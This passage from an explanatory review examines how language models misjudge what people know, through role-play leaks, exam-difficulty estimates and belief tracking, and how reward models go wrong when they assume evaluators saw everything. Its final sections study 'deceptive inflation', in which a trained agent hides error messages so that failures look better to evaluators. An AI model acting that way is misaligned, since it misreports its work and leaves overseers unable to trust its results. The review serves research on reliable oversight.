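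Guo and colleagues think that a question about the director's view can make the model take the next question to be about its own view. The written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B supports this. In that reasoning, the model picked the largest block from its own view in 39 percent of cases with the extra question and 12 percent without it. When the prompt explained that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks and wasn't referring to them, fewer than 1 percent of replies reported the director's view correctly but chose the wrong block. So a model that describes someone's view correctly and then acts wrongly may have misunderstood the request. The effect of an earlier question can't explain Zhang's results, because Zhang asked about the characters' limits in separate runs. In SimpleToM, reminding models what the character knew improved their predictions.

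### Is this the same bias that people have?

Zhang calls the leak a curse of knowledge, and it resembles one because the character acts on information that only the model has. But psychologists usually describe the human bias as an error in judging what others know or think, like the one Fischhoff's students made about their peers. Most of Zhang's models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive, but made mistakes when they wrote something that should have depended on that answer.

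The models may not be estimating what the character knows when they write the reply. When Zhang had them write the same line in the role of the scene's author instead of the character, net use was only 6 points lower. Fiction writers often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things that the characters miss. Zhang suggests that models have learned to continue a scene from this all-knowing point of view. If so, the leak is more like a storytelling error than a misjudgment of what the character knows. This is only a hypothesis, because Zhang studied what the models wrote and not what happened inside them.

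The three psychological accounts of the human bias also fit these results poorly. On the anchoring account, more time to think should bring the answer closer to the character's view. In seven open-weight models, extended reasoning made no significant difference to leaks of foreign speech. It lowered net use for inaudible speech by 8.5 points, but almost all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18. The fluency account would have to explain why a new layout makes the same sentence seem so much more obvious. Failed inhibition fits the results best, but saying that a model failed to hold back what it had read mostly redescribes the leak.

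The director task is a better comparison than the violin task, because people in it also fail to use what they know about someone else's view. But nothing in those experiments resembles a jump from 0 to 62 points because of a different page layout. Zhang tested only models, so we don't know how often a human playing the same characters would reveal knowledge the characters lack.

### Coordination games and other viewpoints

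Coordination games also require models to account for what another player doesn't know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model each receive a profession and try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In an invented example, a chef and a gardener might see "knife", "spade", "herb" and "house". If both know both professions, "herb" is the natural choice. If the chef knows that the other player is a gardener, but the gardener knows nothing about the chef, both should choose "spade".

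Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in both cases. When one player knew more, most of the other 13 models did so only about 20 to 30 percent of the time, usually because the better-informed player failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's profession, they should have picked the neutral word, "house", but even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. This failure is closer to the human bias, because the models' written reasoning often treated private information as shared. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios and classified the reasoning errors, so an independent check would be useful.

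Other studies find egocentric errors that don't involve extra knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, showed 103 models a card that reads "81" from the camera's side and asked what a toy monkey on the other side would see. The correct answer is "18" under the test's rules, which rotate the card 180 degrees. About 76 percent of answers repeated the camera's view. In a follow-up, 24 of the models recognised that the monkey's view was different 90.4 percent of the time, but they barely beat chance at rotating the characters, even when no monkey was involved. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from difficulty with mental rotation.

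In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned models their own priorities, then had them read negotiation transcripts and work out what one negotiator wanted most. The models were right 66.6 percent of the time when their priorities matched the negotiator's and 51.6 percent when they were reversed, although the transcripts were identical. This is a projection of preferences, like the false consensus effect, rather than of knowledge.

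### Removing what the character doesn't know

A game can prevent leaks by never showing the model what its character can't perceive. Zhang tested a filter that uses the game's record to replace each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe. For example, if the character can't see what Alex is hiding, the model might read only that Alex appears to put something away. Across the 11 open-weight models, the filter lowered average net use from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were entitled to know. Deleting the hidden events also stopped the leaks. But in a test with four models, characters mentioned the observable part of an event 32 percent of the time when hidden events were deleted, compared with 100 percent with the filter.

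Asking the model to do its own filtering is less reliable. Having it first list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from that list, lowered net use by about 65 percent on average. This worked very well for models that wrote accurate lists, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91 percent of its lists for foreign speech. Other models removed too much when Zhang told them to rewrite the scene from the character's point of view. For one event, Qwen3.8-27B wrote only that Casey had said something in Japanese, even when the point-of-view character understood Japanese.

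Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, found that older models can do better when they keep the events a character missed and state what the character doesn't know, rather than removing those events. Their prompt asks the model to work out what the character does and does not know before it answers. On false-belief questions from a test called BigToM, GPT-3.5 scored 86.0 percent with this prompt and 70.4 percent when it first filtered out the events the character had missed. GPT-4o scored 96.5 percent with the prompt and 91.5 percent with filtering. Jeon and Lee attribute the lower scores to the strict output format that filtering requires, which can lead a model to delete events the character did see.

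This doesn't conflict with Zhang's result, because Zhang's filter relied on the game's record, not the model's judgment. Explicitly stating the character's limits still left considerable leaks in Zhang's scenes, while the filter left none. But the filter is only as accurate as the record. A game records exactly who was in the room and which languages they speak, whereas a system that talks to real people usually has to guess what they know.

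## Do language models overestimate what real people know?

Researchers can use exam questions to check how well models estimate what real people know. Testing organisations try out questions on large numbers of students, so they know how hard each one is. If a model predicts that most students will get a question right, but most get it wrong, it has overestimated what they know.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, ran this check on 21 models. They used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 793 from a Cambridge test of English reading, and 1,338 reading and writing questions and 1,385 maths questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The models rated each medical and Cambridge question on a numerical scale, and labelled each SAT question easy, medium or hard.

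### Wrong order or wrong level?

Li and colleagues' main measure was rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same questions from easiest to hardest. It is 1 if the orderings match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. When no questions are tied, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's positions in the two orderings. In this invented example, two models predict what percentage of students will answer each of five questions correctly:

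| Question | Real students | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 95% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 85% | 60% |
| 5 | 30% | 80% | 45% |

Model A puts the questions in the right order, so its rank correlation is 1, but it overestimates the students by about 30 points on average. Model B's squared rank differences add up to 16, so its rank correlation is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2, but its average prediction is exactly right. A low rank correlation therefore shows that a model misjudges which questions are harder. A model overestimates people only if, overall, it rates questions as easier for them than they are.

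Li and colleagues found both problems. The average rank correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT maths. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, so their errors were not just random. People may not do much better, since Li and colleagues also cite evidence that human experts' ratings match real difficulty only weakly.

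Newer models seem to order questions by difficulty somewhat better. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the same medical questions. GPT-5 had scored 0.36 on the full set. On an exam for physician assistants, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.49. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.35 on a separate set of medical questions when it rated them one at a time, and 0.42 when it compared them in pairs. These correlations don't measure whether the newer models still overestimate students.

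The ratings in Li and colleagues' study leaned toward "too easy", clustering at the low end of the difficulty scale. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured this lean in more detail in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, using 217 reading and writing questions from a college admission test. The table shows how four models labelled the questions that students found hard. The last column gives the rank correlation for all 217 questions.

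| Model | Called easy | Called medium | Called hard | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20% | 57% | 23% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 0.40 |

GPT-5 ordered the questions better than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but overestimated students far more. GPT-5.4 rated 32 of the 217 questions as medium, but Wang and colleagues' percentages imply that 25 of those were hard. A teacher who asks such a model to write a medium question may well get a hard one.

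In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam on a scale from 1 to 10. Here too, all ten models rated the questions too easy on average. OpenAI's o3 was about 3 points too low, GPT-4o about 1.8 and most of the others about 1. Even with the best prompt for each model, the rank correlations between the models' ratings and actual difficulty were only 0.10 to 0.37.

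However, the size of this underestimate depends on how the models' ratings correspond to the official difficulty values. Brant and colleagues converted those values to a scale of 1 to 10, and their simplest prompts asked only for a whole number in that range. A model that rates a question 4 when the converted value is 5.5 may be overestimating students or using the scale differently. Adding a constant to all of o3's ratings roughly halved its typical error, which fits either explanation.

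In some runs, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5 one easy, one medium and one hard question, correctly labelled, before asking about a new one. GPT-5 still recognised few of the hard questions, which makes it less likely that their results are explained by GPT-5 misunderstanding the labels.

### Does knowing the answer cause the overestimate?

Li and colleagues call their findings a curse of knowledge, and Wang and colleagues suggest the same cause for theirs. But a model can rate questions too easy for other reasons. To isolate the effect of knowledge, a study needs a comparison without that knowledge, like Fischhoff's control group. Li and colleagues included the correct answer in every difficulty-rating prompt and report no comparison without it. Xiong and colleagues also gave their models the answers to the questions they were rating.

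Leaving the answer out would not be enough to test a strong model, because it would usually know the answer anyway. GPT-5 answered between 92 and 98 percent of Li and colleagues' questions correctly on its own. A better test would use questions that a model usually gets wrong and ask it to rate each one with and without the answer. This design suits models because, unlike a person, a model can judge the same question again with no memory of having seen the answer. Zhang used a similar method for fictional characters, changing only the hidden fact in each scene.

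The evidence is mixed. Brant and colleagues describe prompts that included the question and the answer options but not the correct answer. So models can rate questions too easy without being told the answer, although they may have worked it out. Even the smallest model, Llama-3.2 3B, gave ratings about a point too low, though it would presumably have got many of the questions wrong. But o3, one of the strongest models in the study, was furthest off.

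Wang and colleagues' table doesn't show a simple link between ability and overestimation either. GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo and overestimated students more. GPT-4.1 is also more capable, but it called fewer of the hard questions easy than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

If models judged difficulty by how easily they could answer, they should rate the questions they get wrong as harder than the ones they get right. Li and colleagues tested this by pairing a question that a model answered wrongly with one it answered correctly. On average, models rated the question they got wrong as harder in 56 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. GPT-5 had the highest figure, 67 percent. This counts against the idea that most of these models project their own ease onto students, as people do according to the fluency account. The evidence is not decisive, because the prompt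 included the correct answer, which may have made a question look easy to a model that would otherwise have got it wrong.

GPT-5 did worse with more reasoning. At the minimum reasoning setting, it identified some of Wang and colleagues' hard questions and had a rank correlation of 0.52. At the default setting, it identified none, and the correlation fell to 0.46. The anchoring account would predict the opposite. Perhaps working through a question step by step makes it look easier than a student would find it, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

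### Can a model play a student who doesn't know?

One possible remedy is to tell the model to think like a weaker student. Li and colleagues tried this in two ways, one of which was to have models answer questions as a weak student. Their accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical questions fell from 94.6 to 93.9 percent. GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing rose from 88.8 to 91.5 percent.

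This shows that models are poor at pretending not to know, which is different from believing that students know. A chess master may be unable to play convincingly like a beginner and still predict correctly that the beginner will lose. The instruction's effect on difficulty ratings is therefore more relevant, and it was larger. In Wang and colleagues' study, the instruction raised GPT-5's rank correlation from 0.38 to 0.50 on a larger set of 1,338 questions, and GPT-5 began to recognise some of the hard ones. GPT-4.1 became better at recognising hard questions but worse at recognising easy ones, and its rank correlation fell slightly. It seems to have rated questions as harder overall without getting much better at identifying which ones students find difficult. Li and colleagues also found that the effect varied widely between models, and that GPT-5 still rated questions too easy.

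Another approach is to simulate a whole class and count how many of the simulated students answer correctly. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 631 maths questions from a US national assessment. Open-weight models answered as students at four levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", in roughly the proportions found in American schools. The simulated success rates correlated well with the real ones, at up to 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth grade and 0.82 for twelfth grade. Asking models directly what percentage of students would succeed worked less well. Giving the simulated students varied first names also improved the results, although it is unclear why.

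Google's Gemma models predicted the students' results better than some models that were stronger at maths. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that strong models have difficulty making realistic mistakes. But being weaker at maths isn't enough, because the errors also have to fall on the questions that students find hard. Llama 3.1-8B answered 81 percent of the questions correctly when it was not simulating a student, about the same as Gemma-3-27B's 83 percent, yet its simulated classes matched real ones much less closely.

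Using a weaker model avoids the problem because the interpreter knows less, like the second radiologist who reads an X-ray without knowing the outcome. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead told capable models exactly what each student did and didn't know.

They used a 15-question test on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school students had taken. The test involves five skills, such as simplifying a fraction or borrowing from a whole number. Each simulated student received a profile saying which of the five they had mastered. A student who can subtract simple fractions but can't borrow should fail at 4⅓ − 2⅔, for example, because ⅔ is larger than ⅓. In one condition the profiles were random. In another, they followed the proportions that the researchers had estimated from the real students' answers. A third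 group of simulated students had no profile, and the model simply had to predict a typical student's answers. These are the results for Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on:

| | No profile | Random profiles | Profiles in estimated real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with real difficulty | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Average success rate compared with real students | 44 points too high | 16 points too low | 5 points too high |

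The 44-point gap is the most direct evidence in these studies that a model can overestimate people, because a success rate, unlike a rating from 1 to 10, has a fixed meaning. But Mistral Small 3.2 underestimated them, expecting success rates 20 points too low without profiles. The simulated students' scores probably depend heavily on how well the model can subtract fractions. Even when Qwen 3.5 27B played students who had mastered all five skills, they did only about as well as the average real student.

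Profiles also made the simulated students more varied. Without profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five different sets of answers for 536 students, and nearly two-thirds of the simulated students got everything right. With random profiles, it produced 133 different sets, compared with 267 among the real students.

Zhou and colleagues tested only one short exam on a narrow topic, where five skills can cover most of what a student needs. A medical exam would require a far longer list. The 0.90 result also depends on information from the same students whose results the model was predicting. The random profiles needed no such information and did almost as well at ordering the questions, so the details about missing skills seem to have helped most. Reasoning also helped, since Gemini 3.0 Flash without reasoning reached a rank correlation of only 0.54 with random profiles. A model may be able to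 reason about a gap in someone's knowledge once it is told what the gap is, even though more reasoning does little to reveal the gap.

Vaguer descriptions of people are less useful. Brant and colleagues added "students in" and the name of one of seven countries, including Finland and the Dominican Republic, but average ratings varied by only about 0.35 points between countries on a scale of 1 to 10. Data about real students can also partly make up for a less capable model. Wang and colleagues trained ConvBERT, a much smaller language model from 2020, on about 1,000 questions of known difficulty. It reached a rank correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1, the best of the large models, which had no such training.

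### When a user believes something false

In a conversation, a model often doesn't have to guess what users believe, because they say so. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford built a test called KaBLE to see whether models can keep track of such statements. It has 13,000 questions across 13 tasks and covers true and false beliefs in ten subject areas.

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe we use. The right answer is 10 percent, since the question is about the user's belief. Zou explains that the model instead asks for more context and points out that the figure is a myth.

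*Belief in the Machine* (2024), the first paper on KaBLE, reports that models were right 85.7 percent of the time in scenarios with true statements. Accuracy fell to 54.4 percent when they had to confirm that a user held a false belief, but was 80.7 percent when the false belief belonged to someone else.

This has two possible explanations. Knowing the truth may prevent a model from attributing the false belief to the user, which would be a curse of knowledge. Or the model may recognise the belief but correct it anyway, even when the user asked about something else, because it learned in training to correct users' mistakes.

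The gap between scores on users' beliefs and on other people's beliefs favours the second reading. A model has the same information about brains whether the believer is the user or a man called James. If that information were causing the errors, the model should do about equally badly in both cases, but it did 26 points better when the belief was someone else's. A habit of correcting the user would explain the difference, because James isn't part of the conversation.

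The form of the mistake in Zou's example supports the same conclusion. A three-year-old who knows where the ball is says that Sally will look there. The model's equivalent mistake would be to tell the user, "You believe that we use all of our brain." Explaining that the 10 percent figure is a myth makes sense only if the user might believe it.

The models may still sometimes fail to attribute beliefs, since they got about one in five answers wrong when the belief was someone else's. Asking for a prediction instead of a confirmation would separate this failure from a habit of correcting people. A model could read that a user believes the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains, and then say whether that user is likely to be tempted by a pill that promises to unlock the other 90 percent. A model that only has a habit of correcting people should say yes, but one that can't attribute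 the belief should expect the user to see through the advertisement.

The accuracy figures date from 2024, so they may not describe current models. The later tests that Stanford describes covered 24 models, and Zou says even those designed for reasoning were inconsistent. He argues that this matters in medicine and other sensitive areas, because good advice has to start from what the person believes. A patient who thinks antibiotics cure colds needs a different explanation from one who already knows they don't. Zou also warns that a model may fall back on stereotypes when it builds a picture of its user.

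### Assuming people reason too well

Models can also misjudge how people use the information they have. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models assume people are more rational than they are. This mistake differs from the curse of knowledge, but both can lead a model to expect too much of people.

Suppose people can choose between a certain 50 dollars and a 60 percent chance of 100 dollars. The gamble is worth 60 dollars on average, so a model that treats everyone as maximising their average winnings will predict that everyone gambles. Many people would take the 50 dollars, which isn't necessarily irrational, since they may have good reasons to avoid risk. The model has no information that they lack, so this error can't be a curse of knowledge. It would be one if the model had information that the gamble would pay off and therefore predicted that people would take it.

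In the notation of the market experiments, an interpreter under the curse of knowledge uses their own information, I1, in place of the other person's, I0. An interpreter who assumes too much rationality correctly uses I0, but expects the person to reach the best possible forecast from it, E(X|I0). GPT-5 may have made this second mistake when it predicted people's answers in the violin task.

A language model may rate an exam question as easier than it is because it overestimates what students know or how well they reason. A medical student may fail a question because they have never heard of a disease. A student who fails an SAT maths question often has all the information they need on the page but makes a mistake in the working. The ratings alone don't show which of the two the model overestimated, so even a clear tendency to rate questions as too easy doesn't establish that models credit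 people with knowledge they lack.

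## What does a reward model learn if it assumes people knew more than they did?

A choice can have more than one explanation, because what people do depends on what they want and what they believe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. An observer who knows it is closed on Sundays, and assumes Harold knows this too, has to infer some other motive. Perhaps he came to return a book through the night drop box, although that is much more plausible if he is carrying one.

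Engineers face the same problem when they use people's choices to infer what they want. A reward model is a program that learns from human choices or ratings to predict how much people value an outcome or an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, AI companies train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people preferred an answer because they missed its flaws, the reward model may learn that they don't mind the flaws.

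### The standard formula

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the formula that links choices to values in a simple form of this method:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are the options a person chooses between, such as two answers or two records of what a program did. The rewards r(A) and r(B) represent how much the person values each one. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The person chooses A half the time if the two rewards are equal, and about 90 percent of the time if r(A) is higher by 2.2. Training reverses this calculation, so if people choose A over B 90 percent of the time, the reward model learns that A is worth about 2.2 more than B.

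The formula allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in value grows. It has no term for what the person knew. Suppose someone prefers a program with a hidden security hole to a safe one. The formula compares the value of a program with a hole to that of one without, as though the person had known about the hole.

A more realistic formula has people choose by the reward they expect:

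P(A preferred to B) = σ(E_b[r(A)] − E_b[r(B)])

Here E_b[r(A)] is the average reward of everything A might be, weighted by how likely the person thinks each possibility is. If a safe program has a reward of 4, a program with a hole has a reward of −2, and the person thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a hole, the expected reward is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (−2) = 3.7. The person will choose as if the program's reward were 3.7, whether or not it has a hole. The two formulas agree when people know exactly what they are choosing between. Otherwise, the standard formula uses each option's actual reward where it should use the reward the person expects.

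### Two boxes with swapped labels

In an invented example, the left box holds tea and the right box holds coffee, but someone has swapped the labels. A person who trusts the labels picks the left box. People pick the drink they want, going by their own beliefs, 90 percent of the time. An observer who knows what is in the boxes starts with no idea which drink this person prefers. If the observer assumes that the person also knew the contents, Bayes' rule gives

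P(wants tea | picks left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

An observer who allows for the false belief reasons that someone who wanted tea would have picked the left box only by mistake:

P(wants tea | picks left) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The second observer is following Grandy's principle of humanity, and is probably right.

Watching the person make the same choice again doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the observer thinks there is a probability q that the person knows the contents, and the person's knowledge never changes. After n picks of the left box,

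P(wants tea | n left picks) = (q × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − q) × 0.1ⁿ) / (0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ)

As n grows, the terms with 0.1ⁿ soon become negligible and the answer approaches q:

| Observer's q | After 1 pick | After 2 picks | After 10 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 69.5% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 20.7% | 20% |
| 0 | 10% | 1.2% | Under 0.1% |

This happens because a tea drinker who knows the contents and a coffee drinker who trusts the labels behave identically, so the observer's guess about what the person knows determines its conclusion about what the person wants. An observer who is sure that the person knew the contents becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. After ten picks, all four observers predict the next one equally well, since each gives the left box about a 90 percent chance. Checking how well a reward model predicts choices like these would therefore not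 reveal the error.

It would help to watch the person choose between drinks they can see. Suppose the two drinks are now in open cups and the person takes the coffee. For the observer with a q of 0.7, the probability that the person wants tea falls from 70 to 21 percent. The observer with a q of 1 would dismiss the choice as a slip. After ten picks of the left box, the person would have to take coffee from the open cups 11 times before this observer thought they were more likely to prefer coffee.

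The example is artificial in one respect, because anyone who opened the left box and found tea would stop trusting the labels. But people who rate AI answers often move on without learning whether the answer they rated was right.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that when people choose between two options without knowing which is correct, their preferences are easier to identify if the decision is more uncertain. For example, a doctor who always knows whether a patient is ill will treat exactly the patients who need it, which reveals nothing about how the doctor weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary treatment. But a doctor who treats patients only if they have at least a 20 percent chance of being ill evidently thinks that missing an illness is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer can work this out only by knowing how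 likely the illness looked to the doctor. An observer who knew just the final diagnoses, and assumed the doctor had known them too, would see some healthy patients being treated and might conclude that the doctor likes treating healthy people.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People often seem to work out beliefs and desires at the same time. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) showed participants an animated map of a campus where a hungry student looks for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

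The 16 participants who rated this scene judged that he liked Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck wasn't on the map, and that he had probably expected to find it behind the building. Unlike him, they could see the Lebanese truck from the start, but they didn't treat him as if he had known it was there.

Baker and colleagues built a computer model that makes the same kind of inference. In simplified form, it uses Bayes' rule to weigh each combination of beliefs and desires:

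P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the chance that the student would act as he did if he had those beliefs and desires and usually took the most efficient route to what he wanted. His beliefs change along the way, depending on what he can see from each point. The second term is how plausible that combination of beliefs and desires was before he set off.

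The researchers compared this model with a simpler one, TrueBelief, which assumes the student knows where every truck is. They built in this complete curse of knowledge on purpose. A student who knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, and preferred the Korean one, would have had no reason to look, so TrueBelief can explain the detour only as random error. It also can't learn anything about his taste for Mexican food, because a student who knew the Mexican truck was absent would act the same way whether he loved Mexican food or hated it.

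In an earlier version of the study, from 2011, 16 participants rated the student's beliefs and desires in 78 short scenes. Baker and colleagues expected the simpler model to predict the desire ratings moderately well, because people usually walk toward what they want. They report that the full model did substantially better overall.

These experiments show that people can allow for someone's ignorance when that ignorance is easy to see. In the 2011 version, grey shading marked the area outside the student's view in every frame. Participants' own knowledge could still have slightly influenced their ratings, as it did in the violin task, without giving TrueBelief the advantage. The test was also easy for the model, whose success, as *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* points out, comes from restricted settings with few possible beliefs and desires.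 In ordinary life, someone might expect to find far more than three things behind a building.

### Ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) used a similar approach to learn preferences. Its method allows for false beliefs and for temptation, which can lead people to choose things they would rather avoid. It models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation, and calculates which of them would be likely to act as the observed person did.

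In one of their examples, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café when a shorter one leads past a doughnut shop. The person may have wanted to avoid the doughnuts, or may have been heading for a nearby noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The long route is good evidence of a taste for noodles if the person firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if the person knew it was closed. An observer who assumed that everyone knows the opening hours would never consider that the person might have wanted noodles.

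The researchers asked 71 people to explain either this route or another one, without telling them what the person on the map knew. One participant wrote that the person had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The method's three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route were the same as the participants', but there were only four kinds to choose from, so this is a fairly easy test.

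In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The method gave a 59 percent probability that this person really preferred the café, and 54 percent of participants agreed. The margin of error on the 54 percent was seven points, so participants may have been evenly split. A method that ignored temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues judged their method by how well it matched human opinion, because nobody could check what an imaginary walker wanted. This standard is awkward for studying the curse of knowledge, since human judges may have the bias themselves, and a method that matched them perfectly would reproduce any mistakes it causes. The researchers say finding another standard is a priority.

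### When people misunderstand the controls

People can also be wrong about what their own actions do, like a driver who brakes too late on ice. An observer who assumes the driver knew how slippery the road was may think the driver wanted to skid. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a way to avoid this mistake. The method starts with a person's actions on tasks whose goals are already known, and finds the beliefs about the controls that would make those actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

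The known goals make this possible. In the example with the boxes, the observer could ask the person to fetch some coffee. If the person brings the left box, they probably trust the labels, and their earlier choices now suggest that they like coffee. For the observer with a q of 0.7, this errand raises the probability of a false belief from 30 to 79 percent.

Reddy and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls. Pressing "left", for instance, might move a user down. A standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour, which assumed that users knew what the buttons did, learned the wrong rewards. The same method learned accurate rewards when the researchers gave it the users' beliefs, which they had estimated from the known tasks. Another method, which inferred beliefs and rewards from the same behaviour, did better than random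 guessing but much worse than the researchers' method.

They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers then added software that replaced each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

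This is good evidence that the software helped, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. People who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if the game were slower. This part of the study tested whether the software could assist real people, not whether it could learn what they valued. The method needs tasks with known goals, and in tasks like this one it described a player's beliefs with at most seven numbers. Someone's beliefs about whether a long report is accurate would be much harder to describe.

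### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who rate AI systems often can't see everything the systems do. A ChatGPT user, for example, may give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages it came from. Lang and colleagues studied what happens when raters see only part of the record but the standard formula assumes they saw all of it.

In one example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, has to install some software. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The agent can suppress error messages, so if nothing about the installation appears in the log, the agent may have failed silently or never tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that not trying is worth 0, a failure with an error message is worth −5, and a silent failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. An evaluator who thinks both explanations for a silent log are equally likely will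 value it at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3, and will therefore prefer silent failures to open ones, although they are worse. A reward model that sees the full record can tell that the agent hid an error, so under the standard formula it learns that people prefer hidden errors to visible ones.

A more suspicious evaluator, who is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure, will value the log at −5.4, so suppressing the message is no longer worthwhile. With these numbers, suppression is worthwhile whenever the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 5/6, or about 83 percent.

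Lang and colleagues proved that in such cases, if the same events always produce the same observations, the reward model learns how good each course of events looks to the evaluator, not how good it is, even with unlimited data. Training an agent on these rewards can go wrong in two ways. In what they call deceptive inflation, the agent makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding errors. In overjustification, the agent does worse work to prove that it is doing well. They compare the second to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. If training gives the top score to an agent that isn't really the best, and the best agent scores lower, the top-scoring agent must have at least one of these faults.

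They then tried the formula that uses expected rewards, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. In the first two tests below, the agent could suppress error messages. In the last two, a successful installation left no message unless the agent produced a long log, which the evaluator disliked.

| What the evaluator thinks a silent log means | Standard formula | Formula with the evaluator's beliefs |
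|---|---|---|
| Hidden failure, 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| Hidden failure, 90% | Installs with normal log | Doesn't try (best) |
| Success, 90% | Doesn't try | Installs with normal log (best) |
| Success, 10% | Installs with long log | Installs with normal log (best) |

The standard formula never led to the best behaviour, while the other formula did in three of the four tests. Its failure in the first test shows that knowing the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. After a successful installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent switched off error messages, so the ratings reflect only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, a reward of 10 for each produces the same ratings as 20 for success with messages off and 0 for success with messages on. An agent with the second set of rewards would always switch the messages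 off. The second test had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the good result there to luck.

Where there is no such ambiguity, they proved that small errors in estimating the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the rewards, which is encouraging because nobody will know a real person's beliefs exactly. But their evaluator assigns a probability to every possible course of events and calculates averages, which people don't do. The tests also included only a handful of possible actions.

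### Working out what evaluators believed

Lang and Forré (2025) model evaluators more realistically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In their model, evaluators rate an AI system's work by adding up how much they like or dislike each feature they think it has, such as code that runs or a security hole.

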